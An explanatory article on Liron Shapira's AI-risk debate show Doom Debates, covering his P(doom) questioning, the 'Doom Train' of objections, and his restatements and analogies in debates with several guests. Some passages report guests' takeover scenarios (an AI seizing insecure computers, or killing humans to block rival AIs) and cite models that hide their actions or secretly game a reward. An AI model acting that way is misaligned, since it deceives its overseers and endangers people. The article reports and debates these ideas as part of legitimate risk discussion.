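# Liron Shapira's debating methods on Doom Debates and what guests and listeners object to

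## Who Liron Shapira is and how a Doom Debates episode runs

Doom Debates is a YouTube show and podcast on which the host, software entrepreneur Liron Shapira, argues with guests about whether advanced AI will wipe out humanity. It began in June 2024 and comes out once or twice a week. Its slogan is "What's your P(doom)?", where P(doom) is the probability a person gives to such a catastrophe. Guests have included the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, the political streamer Destiny and Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist with a large YouTube following. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, a talk to a group of video makers, Shapira (2026) said that he finds the best-informed people he can, asks why their P(doom) is not 50% or more, as his is, and tries to change their minds.

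### From reader to host

Shapira started programming at nine, studied computer science and runs Relationship Hero, a dating and relationship coaching company. In 2007, at 20, he found the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then writing daily about how to reason well and why a machine much smarter than people would probably kill them. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a mid-2025 conversation with the hosts of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, Shapira compared reading the posts as they appeared to sitting in the hall while Beethoven composed. The readers who gathered around those posts, mostly on the website LessWrong, call themselves rationalists. Shapira doubts he would have learned the importance of changing his mind without them, and he still agrees with Yudkowsky on nearly everything that matters.

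For about fifteen years, Shapira thought the danger was real but decades away. He took ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, as a warning that it was much closer, because the model appeared to reason flexibly and to have a working grasp of what words mean.

In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, a December 2023 interview that he later republished, Shapira put the probability of AI doom at 50% by 2040. He added that anything from 10% to 90% would express the same view, and that he names a single figure because decisions require one. He repeated the 50% in mid-2025, and said it would rise to about 75% if he knew for certain that AIs with a superhuman ability to steer events were coming, because most of his hope is that nobody will build them. In June 2026, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he kept the figure at 50% but moved the date to 2050.

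Before the show, Shapira was, as he puts it, "mostly just a guy on Twitter". He argued online with accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. One opponent was George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded a self-driving company. Some listeners thought Shapira did better against Hotz than Yudkowsky had a couple of weeks earlier, which encouraged him. In 2023 he debated Quintin Pope, a researcher who is optimistic about alignment, the task of giving AI systems goals that suit human interests. Shapira re-released the recording as an episode in March 2026.

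Shapira's debate with Guillaume Verdon, the physicist and startup founder who posts as Beff Jezos, went worse. In a 2024 comment on the show's fundraising page, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, the podcaster Michaël Trazzi wrote that Shapira had kept repeating one question about "inputs / outputs". Trazzi thought the question was fair, but that repeating it gave the audience no sign that Shapira was engaging with Verdon's plan. Shapira replied that he considered it his worst debate.

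He also led chants at protests with PauseAI, a group that wants an international treaty to halt AI development, and spoke for the pessimists on Dr. Phil's talk show. He says other people's podcasts finally pushed him to start his own, which he jokes could have been called "Someone Is Wrong on the Internet, The Podcast". He would hear people like the investor Marc Andreessen dismiss the danger while the host nodded along, and he had no platform to answer from.

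### Size and mission

The show launched on 19 June 2024 and had 640 YouTube subscribers two months later. By February 2026 Shapira reported 150,000, and 96% of the audience was male. Viewing time has not grown in the same way. In mid-2025 he reported 30,000 watch-hours a month and said the figure was doubling about every three months, but the fundraising page, with numbers from September 2026, lists over 20,000 YouTube watch-hours and over 10,000 podcast downloads a month. The same page puts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a popular interview show, about 25 times ahead. Rephonic's *Doom Debates!*, a podcast directory page, lists 170 episodes by late June 2026. Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!*, a similar page, shows that most of them run between 50 minutes and just under two hours.

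Viewers fund nearly all of the show and have given more than $250,000, including $200,000 from one person. The money pays for a full-time producer, Ori Nagel, and some part-time help. Shapira draws no income from the show.

Shapira says the show's mission is to raise awareness of the risk of extinction and to raise the level of discourse. He is happy to call the first aim fearmongering, because he thinks the public is far less afraid than the danger warrants. On the second, he argues that a presidential candidate who refused every debate would face disapproval, yet Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, can go from one friendly podcast to the next without anyone expecting him to defend his views against an opponent. Shapira wants a forum prominent enough that such people can no longer comfortably ignore an invitation. About one in ten of his public invitations on Twitter succeeds.

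In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* (August 2026), Shapira combined both halves into the single aim of lowering P(doom) through a media institution that offers good debate to a general audience. He hopes to make it normal for everyone to hold a considered position on extinction risk, ideally one that puts the chance at 1% or higher.

### Kinds of episode

Guest episodes range from debate to interview. When Shapira mostly agrees with a guest, as he does with Yudkowsky, he may plan for about 80% interview and 20% debate. He finds the two hard to separate even in a real debate, because he has to probe a position before he can attack it, and probing makes for a good interview.

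In a reaction episode, Shapira has no guest and answers somebody else's interview or article point by point, as he did when the psychologist Steven Pinker talked about AI on another podcast. He told Trazzi in 2024 that reactions are quick to make, that they let him take on prominent people who have not agreed to debate him, and that he can often argue better when he doesn't have to do it in real time. The reaction episode on the YouTuber David Shapiro was supposed to be a debate until Shapiro changed his mind about coming. In the show's first months, Shapira planned to make two reaction or solo episodes a week and a debate every two weeks, and he expected to drop the reactions as more of their subjects agreed to come on the show.

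Doom Debates later added live call-in shows. They were monthly in early 2026, and Play Podcasts lists one for each of the last three weeks of May. In *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC's Datacenter Ban*, the live show of 25 March 2026, Shapira answered typed questions and posted a link that let any viewer join him on air. Callers normally appear on video, but he let one join by voice alone because the caller had donated. He joked that money and video are interchangeable on his show.

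Shapira occasionally experiments with the format. On 6 June 2026, at LessOnline, a rationalist gathering in Berkeley, Shapira (2026) defended the claims that godlike AI is coming soon, that humanity will fail to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal equilibrium. Challengers came up one at a time to debate him, and the audience voted on when to replace them.

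### The working vocabulary

A few ideas turn up in almost every episode, often without explanation. P(doom) is a person's subjective probability of doom, like a bettor's estimate for an event that has never happened before. "Doom" covers human extinction and comparably terrible outcomes. Shapira counts an outcome as doom if humanity permanently loses more than 99% of the value its future could have held, so doom is possible even if some people survive. Someone whose P(doom) is 50% by 2050 thinks doom is as likely as not by then.

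Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at achieving outcomes across most domains. Shapira would rather talk about the power to steer the future than use the word "intelligence." An example would be an AI that could direct a national space program better than the best human managers.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. On this view, a machine could be brilliant at science and business and still have no goal except making more paperclips. A guest who expects very smart AIs to become moral just because they are smart rejects the thesis.

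Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival, because those help with almost any goal. EJJ, the caller without video, questioned the danger with the example of a robot told to fetch a Starbucks coffee. The robot could take over the world and ban all cars to avoid being run over, but crossing the road in a construction worker's vest would be much easier and more likely to work. Shapira conceded that current AI agents pursue their tasks calmly, and said this had changed his view somewhat. He still expects more powerful systems to grab more resources, and he thinks a single one that escapes its limits could be enough.

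In an argument, a crux is a point that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Shapira gave the Bayesian Conspiracy hosts one of his own. He said his theory would be in trouble if AIs came to steer large projects better than the best humans can and no catastrophe began. If progress stalled for ten years, he would push back his predicted dates but still believe that such AIs, once they exist, mean doom.

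Double crux is a method in which two people who disagree look for a shared crux, a question whose answer could change either person's mind, and argue about that. Suppose one of them fears AI because she thinks capable systems will seek power, and the other is relaxed because he thinks they won't. Each would change their mind if persuaded about power-seeking, so they can focus on that question. Shapira compares the method to planting a flag and letting the other side try to capture it. He complains that most guests would rather dodge the question than reveal what could change their minds.

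A person passes an ideological Turing test by stating an opponent's view so well that people who hold it would accept the statement as their own. Shapira practised this before he debated Robin Hanson, an economist who doubts that superintelligence is near. In a warm-up episode, he defended Hanson's side against another guest.

A strawman is a weaker or different version of someone's view, attacked in place of the real one. Shapira strongly objects to the common claim that Yudkowsky wants to bomb data centers, which he considers false. By his account, Yudkowsky called for an international treaty on AI, with airstrikes as a last resort against a violator who refuses every peaceful demand to shut down.

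### The order of a debate

Before recording an episode, Shapira writes an outline of the guest's positions, and in a busy week he may listen to eight hours or more of material. For the economist Noah Smith, he used his podcast player to listen to thousands of words of Smith's blog posts, so that he could quote Smith's own sentences to him and ask what he had meant. He needed little preparation for Destiny, because he planned to walk him through the standard case for doom and see where he objected. When a guest works in a field that Shapira can't learn in a week, he asks the guest to help write the outline.

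A recent episode usually opens with a short reel of highlights. Shapira and Nagel may spend a couple of hours on it, because about half the viewers leave within the first minute. An introduction follows, and then the P(doom) question, which robots sing in a theme song. In *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, a debate with a political writer who finds the case for doom unconvincing, Shapira spent a few minutes on Hanania's politics and the state of political discourse and reached the question at three and a half minutes. With the physicist Daniel Holz, who helps set the Doomsday Clock, he reached it after four and a half minutes.

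Shapira spends most of the remaining time looking for where he and the guest disagree. He uses what he calls the Doom Train, which presents the case for doom as a series of claims, each a stop where a doubter may get off. He says that he can't properly argue back until he has established what the guest believes, and that establishing it can take the whole two hours.

When a debate goes to plan, it ends with a recap of the cruxes raised. In the timestamps Doom Debates published for an episode with John Alioto, an engineer who disputes Shapira's reading of the airstrike remark, a "debate wrap-up" begins at about 53 minutes, followed by one last question and closing thoughts. In the autumn of 2026, a commenter on the fundraising page suggested that each side also state what evidence would change its mind, and that the show publish the answers and return to them later. Shapira said he would try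 it on some guests.

He first meant to call the whole show Doom Train. Guests hardly ever change their minds on air, but he told the Bayesian Conspiracy hosts that he still finds the episodes worthwhile because there are so many possible positions. He said everybody has their own "doom DNA", a particular combination of views on the argument's claims, and he conceived of the show as a catalogue of these, much as a genetic testing company sequences its customers. Most of the stops look to him like "hopium", or wishful thinking, but the variety makes the show interesting.

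## Asking every guest for a probability, a scenario and a Doom Train stop

Shapira asks most guests the same three questions: how likely doom is, how it would most likely happen, and which claim in the case for doom they reject. A probability alone gives him little to argue with, so he uses the other two questions partly to find out what the guest meant by it.

### What a P(doom) commits a speaker to

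Shapira's mid-2025 figures were 50% overall and about 75% if AI better than humans at steering outcomes arrives. If the risk without such AI is near zero, the first figure is the second multiplied by the chance of arrival:

0.50 = 0.75 × P(arrival), so P(arrival) = 0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

That commits him to a two-thirds chance that such AI arrives by 2040, his deadline at the time. His 50% chance of survival then consists of about 33 points in which nobody builds the AI in time and 17 in which somebody does and humanity survives. If he allowed a 10% risk from weaker AI, the chance of arrival by 2040 would drop to about 62%. An opponent can now dispute either factor separately. Someone who accepts the 75% but gives such AI a 20% chance of arriving by then has a P(doom) of 15%.

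Shapira's 50% also depends on a deadline, which he has since moved to 2050. If the risk were the same each year from 2026 onward, 50% by 2050 would mean about 33% by 2040. His estimate has therefore fallen even though he still quotes 50%, but the change is small compared with the range of 10% to 90% that he once said would express the same view.

Two of Shapira's guests share the 50% estimate of doom but mean different things by it. In *Jim Babcock's Mainline Doom Scenario* (2025), Babcock, a developer of the LessWrong website, said survival would mostly come from alignment research going well, or from enough coordination to allow more time for it. In *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It* (2026), Mostaque, who co-founded the image-generation company Stability AI, called the outcomes "very binary". He hopes to improve the odds by giving governments and citizens their own open-source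 AI.

A guest's answer can also depend heavily on the definition of doom. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira got two figures from Lumpenspace, a blogger who wants more intelligence in the world and doesn't much mind whose it is. Lumpenspace put the chance of a universe with nothing of value at close to zero. He gave about 30% for a universe with no biological humans, probably within two generations, and preferred to say that humans would be "superseded".

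It isn't obvious which of these is Lumpenspace's P(doom). Shapira defines doom as losing nearly all the value the future could have held, and he told Lumpenspace that he could accept digital descendants as worthy successors. By that standard, the 30% counts as doom only if whatever replaces humans is worthless. Lumpenspace thinks it can't be, because he rejects the orthogonality thesis and expects smarter minds to have more interesting goals. Less than nine minutes in, Shapira suggested that this was their main crux. The number alone would have put Lumpenspace somewhat below Shapira and hidden their disagreement about what would be worth having after humans are gone.

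### The case against giving a number

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the Increments podcast, rejected the question altogether when they came on Doom Debates in November 2024. Both have mathematical training. Masrani did his PhD in machine learning, and Chugg was working on one in statistics and machine learning. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that knowledge grows when people make bold guesses and try to refute them. Shapira is a Bayesian, so he thinks a rational person's beliefs come in degrees that behave like probabilities, and that evidence should move them up or down.

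Chugg said any figure he gave would vary wildly from day to day and that he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. Masrani said he had a principle against putting numbers on beliefs. Shapira tried easier versions, asking first about human extinction or collapse from any cause in the next century, then whether the chance was above one in a million, and finally whether humanity's bridge to the future felt solid or rickety. Masrani never gave a probability, but he said the bridge felt solid and agreed that he wouldn't have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis.

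Their main complaint was that people compare such numbers with probabilities based on data. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by counting asteroids and modeling their orbits, but nobody has a comparable model of nuclear war or superintelligence. Masrani's example was the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with one in ten for AI, and lists these beside much smaller figures for natural disasters. Masrani argued that "probability" means two different things in that list, and that using the same word for both makes a guess seem as reliable as a figure based on counting.

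Chugg added that people might as well skip the number. Suppose one analyst puts the risk of nuclear war at one in ten and another at one in fifty. Each will ask the other why, and they will start discussing mobilization, arsenals and incentives. Those arguments might change somebody's mind, but in his view writing down a new figure afterward adds nothing.

Masrani was happy to rate strength of belief on a ten-point scale, as doctors do for symptoms, and objected only to calling a point on it a probability. That left much less to dispute, and Shapira challenged the remaining difference. He said he couldn't tell whether the chance of nuclear war this century was 1%, 5% or 90%, but he was confident that it was more than ten times the chance of a large asteroid strike, and he asked whether he was crazy to claim that. Chugg replied by asking what Shapira meant by approximating an ideal, and neither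 he nor Masrani said what was wrong with the comparison. It was a good challenge because the comparison seems sensible even though it is between a guess and a count.

Shapira's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the evidence so far and combines their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. No person can carry it out, and Shapira doesn't claim to; he opens his refrigerator, for example, by muscle memory. But he claims that whenever a brain predicts well, it must be doing something with roughly the same structure. Masrani answered that this ideal applies only to people who accept certain assumptions about how degrees of belief should work, which he doesn't. He also follows Popper in rejecting all induction, the inference from past cases to future ones. Shapira put off discussing the assumptions,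 so his appeal to the ideal explains his practice but gives a Popperian little reason to adopt it.

Shapira did better when he asked whether they would stake $10 against his $1,000 on either side of the coming presidential election. Both were willing. A bettor breaks even on those terms if the chosen candidate has about a 1% chance of winning, so accepting implies a belief that the chance is higher. Chugg conceded that he would no longer want the bet if Shapira lowered the $1,000 far enough. He said Shapira could call the result an expected value, as long as he didn't confuse it with one computed from a data set. But Chugg was still conceding that a rough personal probability can guide a choice, which is most of what Shapira needs when he asks a guest for one.

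### Calibration and its limits

Shapira cited prediction markets to show that such numbers can also be accurate. In these markets, people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as a probability. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Shapira said that events given a 70% chance on the forecasting site Manifold had happened about 68% of the time, on questions for which nobody had a statistical model.

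Masrani replied that this held only over short horizons, perhaps a year, and that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made his name studying expert forecasters, considers predictions beyond ten years a fool's errand. Many short-range questions are also easy. Shapira took this reply as a near-total concession, since the two guests had begun by denying that such numbers meant anything. They said they had conceded nothing, because they had always allowed prediction where knowledge is good. Still, Shapira had answered the claim that a probability needs a data set, at least for questions such as whether Russia will invade Ukraine, where a market has no record of past cases to draw on.

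Chugg also objected that a market's calibration doesn't belong to any one trader. He cited the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Elite forecasters get about 0.2, which he translated as being right 60% to 65% of the time. (A calibrated forecaster who scores 0.2 could be right anywhere from 60% to 72% of the time, so he chose the lower part of the range.) In his closing remarks, he said that accuracy rising to 70% and beyond would start to falsify his view. Shapira protested that nobody can be highly accurate about chaotic events and that calibration was the fair test. Chugg thought this proved his point, because if the future is that chaotic, probability is a poor tool for reasoning about it.

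Earlier in the debate, Masrani had asked how markets priced doom. Shapira explained that they can't price it, because nobody can collect on a winning bet after the world ends. Masrani accused him of trusting markets only when their prices matched his views. The accusation was unfair, since the defect is real and anyone could identify it in advance. Shapira also offered a private bet that avoids the defect: the other side would pay him $1,000 now, and he would repay double plus interest in 20 years if everyone was still around.

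However, his explanation also means he can't rely on the markets as evidence for his doom estimate. The markets show that many traders with money or reputation at stake can price events a few months away. He said his estimate came from the same kind of reasoning, but his 50% is one man's estimate, over decades, of an event that has never happened, and no track record bears on it. Masrani and Chugg's objection stands on this point, which matters most for a show whose slogan is a probability.

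Shapira still has reason to ask. Guests who refuse, as the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley also did, usually have reasons worth hearing, and guests who answer give a rough idea of how strongly they hold a belief, which Masrani himself would allow. The problem is comparing the answers as though they were measurements.

### The mainline scenario

Shapira's second question is about the guest's mainline scenario, the course of events they think most likely. He asked Mostaque to "do the Monte Carlo simulation" and describe the plausible outcome it produced. A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model many times with random inputs, so a single run shows one possible outcome, not necessarily the most likely one. Mostaque described, in one sentence, an AI capable of spreading itself that decides the only way to stop a rival AI from appearing is to get rid of all the humans.

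Shapira then asked why anyone would build such an AI. Mostaque said the builders would want something else, and the AI would come to want to persist. He cited models that already hide what they are doing, and one that had been rewarded for using a calculator and so kept secretly adding one and one. Playing devil's advocate, Shapira said that model had still done far more good than harm, so perhaps developers could keep fixing small failures as they appeared. Mostaque replied that evasive behavior grows with capability.

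Shapira had earlier divided the case for doom into whether AI *can* kill everyone and whether it *will*. Mostaque thought it definitely can, so viewers could tell that his 50% reflected only his uncertainty about whether it will.

Shapira asked Babcock whether doom would more likely come through FOOM, a very rapid burst of AI self-improvement, or through AI slowly taking over the economy. Babcock expected something fairly sudden, in which an AI notices how poor the world's computer security is, seizes other machines, and multiplies its computing power a thousandfold within the first hour. He raised the usual counterargument himself, that smartphones took many generations of manufacturing and an AI that needed ten rounds of laboratory experiments couldn't finish before somebody cut the power. But he thinks simulation could replace enough of the experiments. A doubter can check and dispute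 specific claims about computer security or the limits of simulation, which is much easier than arguing about a probability of 50%.

Shapira's mainline scenario is FOOM, with large parts of the plan under way in days or hours. He told the Bayesian Conspiracy hosts that he was "bringing FOOM back", and he had invited Babcock partly to work out how his version of it had changed. In 2007, he would have said that an AI able to pass for human in conversation was probably less than a year from taking over, which he now says was wrong. He was also nervous in 2023 when programmers put GPT-4 in a loop that told it to keep choosing its next action, but nothing terrible happened. This may be the best argument for asking about scenarios, because events before 2040 can contradict a scenario in a way that they can't contradict a 50% chance of doom by 2040.

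Asking a guest for only one scenario could mislead listeners in two ways. Detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, because each added step also has to happen. A listener might therefore find Mostaque's story more convincing than "AI kills us somehow", although the story can't be likelier than the general claim that includes it. A skeptic might also give the story a 5% chance and conclude that doom has a 5% chance, when ten independent routes at 5% each would give a combined chance of about 40%.

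Babcock made the related point that an AI could try many schemes at once, though people imagine it choosing only the best one. Shapira agreed and imagined a thousand schemes, each with a 1% chance of success. If the schemes were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed. They probably wouldn't be independent, since people who caught the first attempt would watch for others, but Babcock's point is fair and also applies to scenarios.

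Shapira doesn't always distinguish a guest's particular scenario from their total probability of doom. Later in the episode he referred to Mostaque's "own mainline doom scenario that you think is fifty percent likely", and then described it as everybody dying. Mostaque agreed. But the 50% was his figure for doom by any route, so his particular scenario must be less likely than that. Shapira could find out how much less with one more question. He does allow for other routes in his own view, and told the Bayesian Conspiracy hosts that even without FOOM he sees a slippery slope on which people lose their economic leverage.

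### Riding the Doom Train

The third question is where the guest gets off the Doom Train. In Shapira's account to the same hosts, the main stops come in this order, each named by the objection:

1. Superintelligence isn't coming soon. Robin Hanson gets off here, because he has seen earlier AI booms fizzle and can imagine another century without it.
2. There isn't much room above human intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in the 1970s, once found it hard to imagine a mind smarter than Einstein's, though Shapira says he has since changed his view.
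3. Very smart AIs will become moral, so the orthogonality thesis is false.
4. AIs won't seek power, so instrumental convergence is false. They could just be "chill buddies".
5. Alignment is hard, but people will manage it. Shapira associates this stop with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

Anyone still on the Doom Train after that should have a high P(doom). Shapira has also published a version with 83 stops, many of which are different reasons for rejecting the same claim.

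If doom requires all five claims, a person needs about 87% confidence in each, given the ones before it, to reach 50% overall. At 60% each, the result is about 8%. A guest can therefore find every claim more likely than not and still be far from Shapira's conclusion, a consequence he doesn't dwell on. Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* records that Liam Robins, whose estimate later rose on the show, arrived at 3.38% in his own Doom Train post. Shapira would presumably reply that the train is really a "lattice work" of arguments, as he told Brodski and Zuber, so nobody should multiply the probabilities together.

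Two of the 2026 guests show that the stops on the Doom Train don't form a single line. Shapira spent much of Mostaque's episode on the second stop, arguing that AI could have the equivalent of a thousand IQ points. Mostaque agreed that AIs would eventually beat any group of humans, but said that existing levels of intelligence would be enough for doom if they were well organized and persuasive. Lumpenspace gets off at the third stop and still gives a 30% chance that biological humans disappear. The stop where a guest gets off shows which claim they reject, but it may have little effect on what they expect to happen.

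Away from the show, Shapira lets people name their objections in any order. With guests, he has tended to go through the stops systematically, and *Moshe Vardi AI Doom Debate* has a Doom Train segment of about eight minutes. Eneasz Brodski, one of the Bayesian Conspiracy hosts, told Shapira he was feeling "a little bit of train fatigue". Brodski said he would rather hear a guest's one or two biggest stops in depth and let regular viewers piece together the full set from different episodes. Shapira called it a good point and said maybe he should find out those stops beforehand.

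In 2026 Shapira has sometimes covered many points in turn and sometimes only a few. With Lumpenspace, in a debate that Doom Debates lists at 59 minutes, he mentioned the limited time and went almost straight to orthogonality and the powers of superintelligence. At LessOnline, he defended only three claims. But with Mostaque he still checked one "load-bearing" belief after another, from timelines and headroom to whether AI could kill everyone, although the two agreed about nearly all of it. He found Lumpenspace's main stop by following up the P(doom) answer on air, so that episode is no evidence that he now asks in advance.

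Shapira's name for most of the stops, "hopium", is a harder problem. The notes for Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments* also raise the possibility that AI boosters are "just serving sophisticated cope". Both words describe a motive without showing that the objection is wrong, and they make doom the default that everyone else has to argue against. Hanson's objection rests on the history of AI booms, which is evidence even if Shapira finds it weak. "Hopium" fits Lumpenspace even less well, because he isn't hoping that humans will survive.

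Shapira used the nickname in friendly company, and when he argues the optimists' side against Mostaque or Babcock, he does it properly, with examples. But he presents the Doom Train as a way to record where people disagree, and a guest who has heard the nickname knows how he will judge their answer. Masrani likewise prejudged the opposing view when he grouped AI doom with the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse before Shapira had made his case.

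## Restating a guest's view and testing it by analogy

When a guest rejects a claim on the Doom Train, Shapira usually tries to restate their view. His restatements often begin with "It sounds like" and end with "right?" If the guest agrees, he draws out an implication or describes a parallel case, and asks whether they accept that too. For example, a guest might say that AI is safe because people can unplug it. Shapira could restate this as saying that nobody needs to fear a program running on a machine with an off switch, then ask whether that also holds for computer viruses. The guest then has to find a difference between AI and viruses or retract something they said. When the parallel case is absurd, this is a reductio by analogy.

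Shapira defended the habit to the Bayesian Conspiracy hosts. He estimated that "probably more than 50%" of what he says in debates is an ideological Turing test. He adopts the guest's point of view, works out what it implies about a hypothetical case, and lets the guest correct themselves. He said viewers often tell him that he got the best out of someone who normally frustrates them.

This defence covers both Shapira's summary of a guest's view and the implications he draws from it, but only the summary is an ideological Turing test. A guest can accept the summary and still reject the implications, so the defence works only if guests get a real chance to object and he then argues against the corrected version. He also likened his method to "pacing and leading", a term from hypnosis for matching a person's behavior and then steering it, which is roughly what a critic would accuse him of.

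Misstating a guest's view does little harm if the host corrects himself when the guest objects. If he keeps arguing against the wrong version, he is attacking a strawman. Even when the restatement is accurate, an analogy can be unfair if it assumes the point in dispute. Lumpenspace, Masrani, Chugg and Stanley don't seem to have used the word "strawman" about Shapira, but in each of their debates a guest objected to how he had put things.

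### Lumpenspace on morality

Lumpenspace, the blogger who expects smarter minds to have more interesting goals, came on the show in 2026. Shapira first took him to believe that "the arc of intelligence bends toward morality". Lumpenspace said "no" seven times in a row. He said he had no idea what morality a superintelligence would have, only that its goals wouldn't be boring. He thought it might fill the universe with things that look horrible to us. He said a picture of a modern city would have terrified an Australopithecus, one of our distant ancestors, and he was glad that those creatures never managed to align us.

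Shapira tried again a minute later. In this version, the AI might not be moral by human standards, and might even kill everyone gruesomely, but it would be interesting and therefore fine. Lumpenspace replied that "morality and intelligence go together", and that we can look back in horror at how brutal our ancestors' goals were. This was close to the view he had just rejected. Shapira asked what was wrong with his description and shortened it to say that we would think the AI's behavior was bad, just as past humans would think ours was, but that it would be fine anyway. Lumpenspace agreed that it would.

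Shapira's first restatement was therefore wrong but had some basis. Lumpenspace seems to think that morality improves with intelligence, and that less intelligent creatures can't recognize the improvement. In Shapira's version, "morality" suggested something that people today would approve of. Lumpenspace objected and Shapira revised, which is how Shapira says the method should work, and this separated the two meanings in under three minutes. The highlights at the start of the episode include the rejected line along with the repeated noes and the correction.

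Once they agreed on a restatement of Lumpenspace's view, Shapira began to test it. He said that values can bend without breaking. Many ancient people would have condemned homosexuality, but he guessed that at least 20% of all humans who ever lived would approve of modern life overall if they heard a full description. He thought Lumpenspace was letting morality bend so far that it broke.

Lumpenspace thought most people from 5,000 years ago would be horrified. He also attacked the comparison, asking why Shapira would consult them and not creatures from a million years ago, since Shapira says the gap between humans and superintelligence is like the gap between an ant and a human. Shapira answered that people, unlike rats, can wonder what the world will be like in a century because human minds have crossed a threshold of generality. Lumpenspace called it "an incredible coincidence" that the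 threshold should fall exactly where humans are.

The threshold gives Shapira a reason to ask ancient people, and not rats, to judge the future. But he switches to ants when he wants to show how far AI could surpass us, and Lumpenspace was right to make him explain why.

### Chess, mice and nanobots

Lumpenspace also argued that nobody can predict how a superintelligence will think. Shapira answered that a weak chess player can't predict a much stronger opponent's next move, but can predict that the opponent will win. Lumpenspace asked whether a mouse should therefore model a human as an agent that will "win at taking cheese", and called the idea kind of stupid.

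It was a good retort. Everybody knows what a chess player is trying to do, because the rules define winning. A mouse that assumed humans were competing for cheese would be treating them as cleverer mice. Lumpenspace and Shapira disagree about what a superintelligence would want, so an analogy in which the goal is already fixed can't settle the question. The chess analogy does show that an agent's results can be predictable even when its moves aren't, which was all Shapira needed it to show at that moment.

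Shapira replied that cheese isn't humanity's goal, but that a society of mice could safely predict losing territory once humans moved in. Lumpenspace asked whether a mouse could predict that, and Shapira admitted that it would need some ability to reason. Lumpenspace then said that if reasoning is the great threshold and we have already passed it, superintelligence can't be so far above us. Shapira said that humans can reason about anything, but that a better thinker could still crush us.

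The territory version is a better analogy because the mice don't need to know what the humans want. It relies only on instrumental convergence, since even an AI that wanted only more intelligence would have a use for land and energy. But Lumpenspace already accepted that AI might supersede humans. He denied that the result would be worthless, and the mice's loss of territory doesn't show that it would be. He could reply that humans built valuable things on the land they took, such as museums.

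Shapira's next test was about paperclips. Lumpenspace agreed that a universe full of them would have no value, but said that no intelligence able to create one would do so, because it would be boring. Shapira imagined writing a program that could plan a route to any goal and telling it to make paperclips. He asked when it would stop, since he hadn't programmed boredom into it. He took Lumpenspace to be saying that such an agent would eventually pause and ask for something else to do. Lumpenspace corrected him again, saying that such an agent "will not exist" because choosing between goals is part of what intelligence is for.

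This thought experiment assumes the point in dispute, because the orthogonality thesis says that such a program is possible and Shapira began by supposing he had written one. He did better when he offered evidence, citing the sushi chef Jiro, who seems intelligent and wants only to make perfect sushi. Lumpenspace answered that nobody can imagine the great mathematician John von Neumann setting out to be the world's best at sudoku. Shapira conceded some correlation between intelligence and interesting goals, but doubted it was strong enough to rely on.

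Shapira's worst misreading came later, when they discussed nanobots. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI secretly builds microscopic robots that kill everyone on Earth at the same moment. Lumpenspace thought this was physically impossible because the robots would need energy, a way to travel and a way to communicate, and no amount of intelligence removes such limits. Shapira asked whether he really thought chaos would protect our species, whether humanity could respond to the robots' radio signals, and whether their energy supply would be the bottleneck that "saves humanity". Lumpenspace said no to all three. He was arguing about what a superintelligence could do, and said outright that humanity "can die in other ways".

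For more than three minutes, Shapira kept attributing to the guest a claim that the guest kept rejecting. This is the episode's clearest example of a wrong restatement that continued after a correction. Shapira did concede that killing everyone in the same second was "a little tricky" and gave the robots a week instead. A few minutes later, he accurately described the disagreement as one about how powerful superintelligence can be.

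Shapira also compared Lumpenspace to a regional chess master who insists that his queen has an area covered against Magnus Carlsen, probably the best player alive. Lumpenspace replied that it was more as if Carlsen had announced that he'd rolled snake eyes and so his opponent was dead. Carlsen can beat a weaker player's defences, but he still has to follow the rules of chess. Shapira was treating the physical obstacles as a weak player's defences, while Lumpenspace was treating them as the rules. The analogies can't show who is right, because that depends on whether the robots would exceed the limits on energy and communication, and Lumpenspace only asserted that they would.

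Near the end of the debate, Shapira summed up his guest's view as saying that a goal-seeking machine can't pursue uninteresting goals. Lumpenspace, who had earlier said that such a machine wouldn't exist, replied that it can pursue them, but that rivals who want intelligence will outcompete it. Shapira's restatement was fair to the earlier claim, and it led Lumpenspace to a new one that is easier to defend. Shapira answered that a machine could pursue intelligence purely as a means, until it was able to conquer the world for the sake of paperclips.

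With time running out, Shapira admitted he hadn't put "a really precise pin" in Lumpenspace's position and asked him to recap the disagreement. Lumpenspace said Shapira thinks an agent can keep improving itself without changing its goal, while he himself thinks becoming more intelligent changes the goal. Shapira accepted this as a good definition of their dispute over orthogonality. The recap took well under a minute and was the clearest statement of their disagreement in the episode.

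### Hypotheses, proofs and a drunk with a coin

Masrani and Chugg, the podcasters who refuse to treat beliefs as probabilities, had caught a different misreading in 2024. It concerned Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Masrani asked where hypotheses come from. Shapira took this for what he called "a popular gotcha" and explained the danger of a bad prior, the probability given to a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Someone who starts out 99.99% sure that Zeus exists, he said, could see plenty of contrary evidence and still believe. Masrani told him that he had misunderstood, because the question was about the source of the hypotheses, not their prior probabilities.

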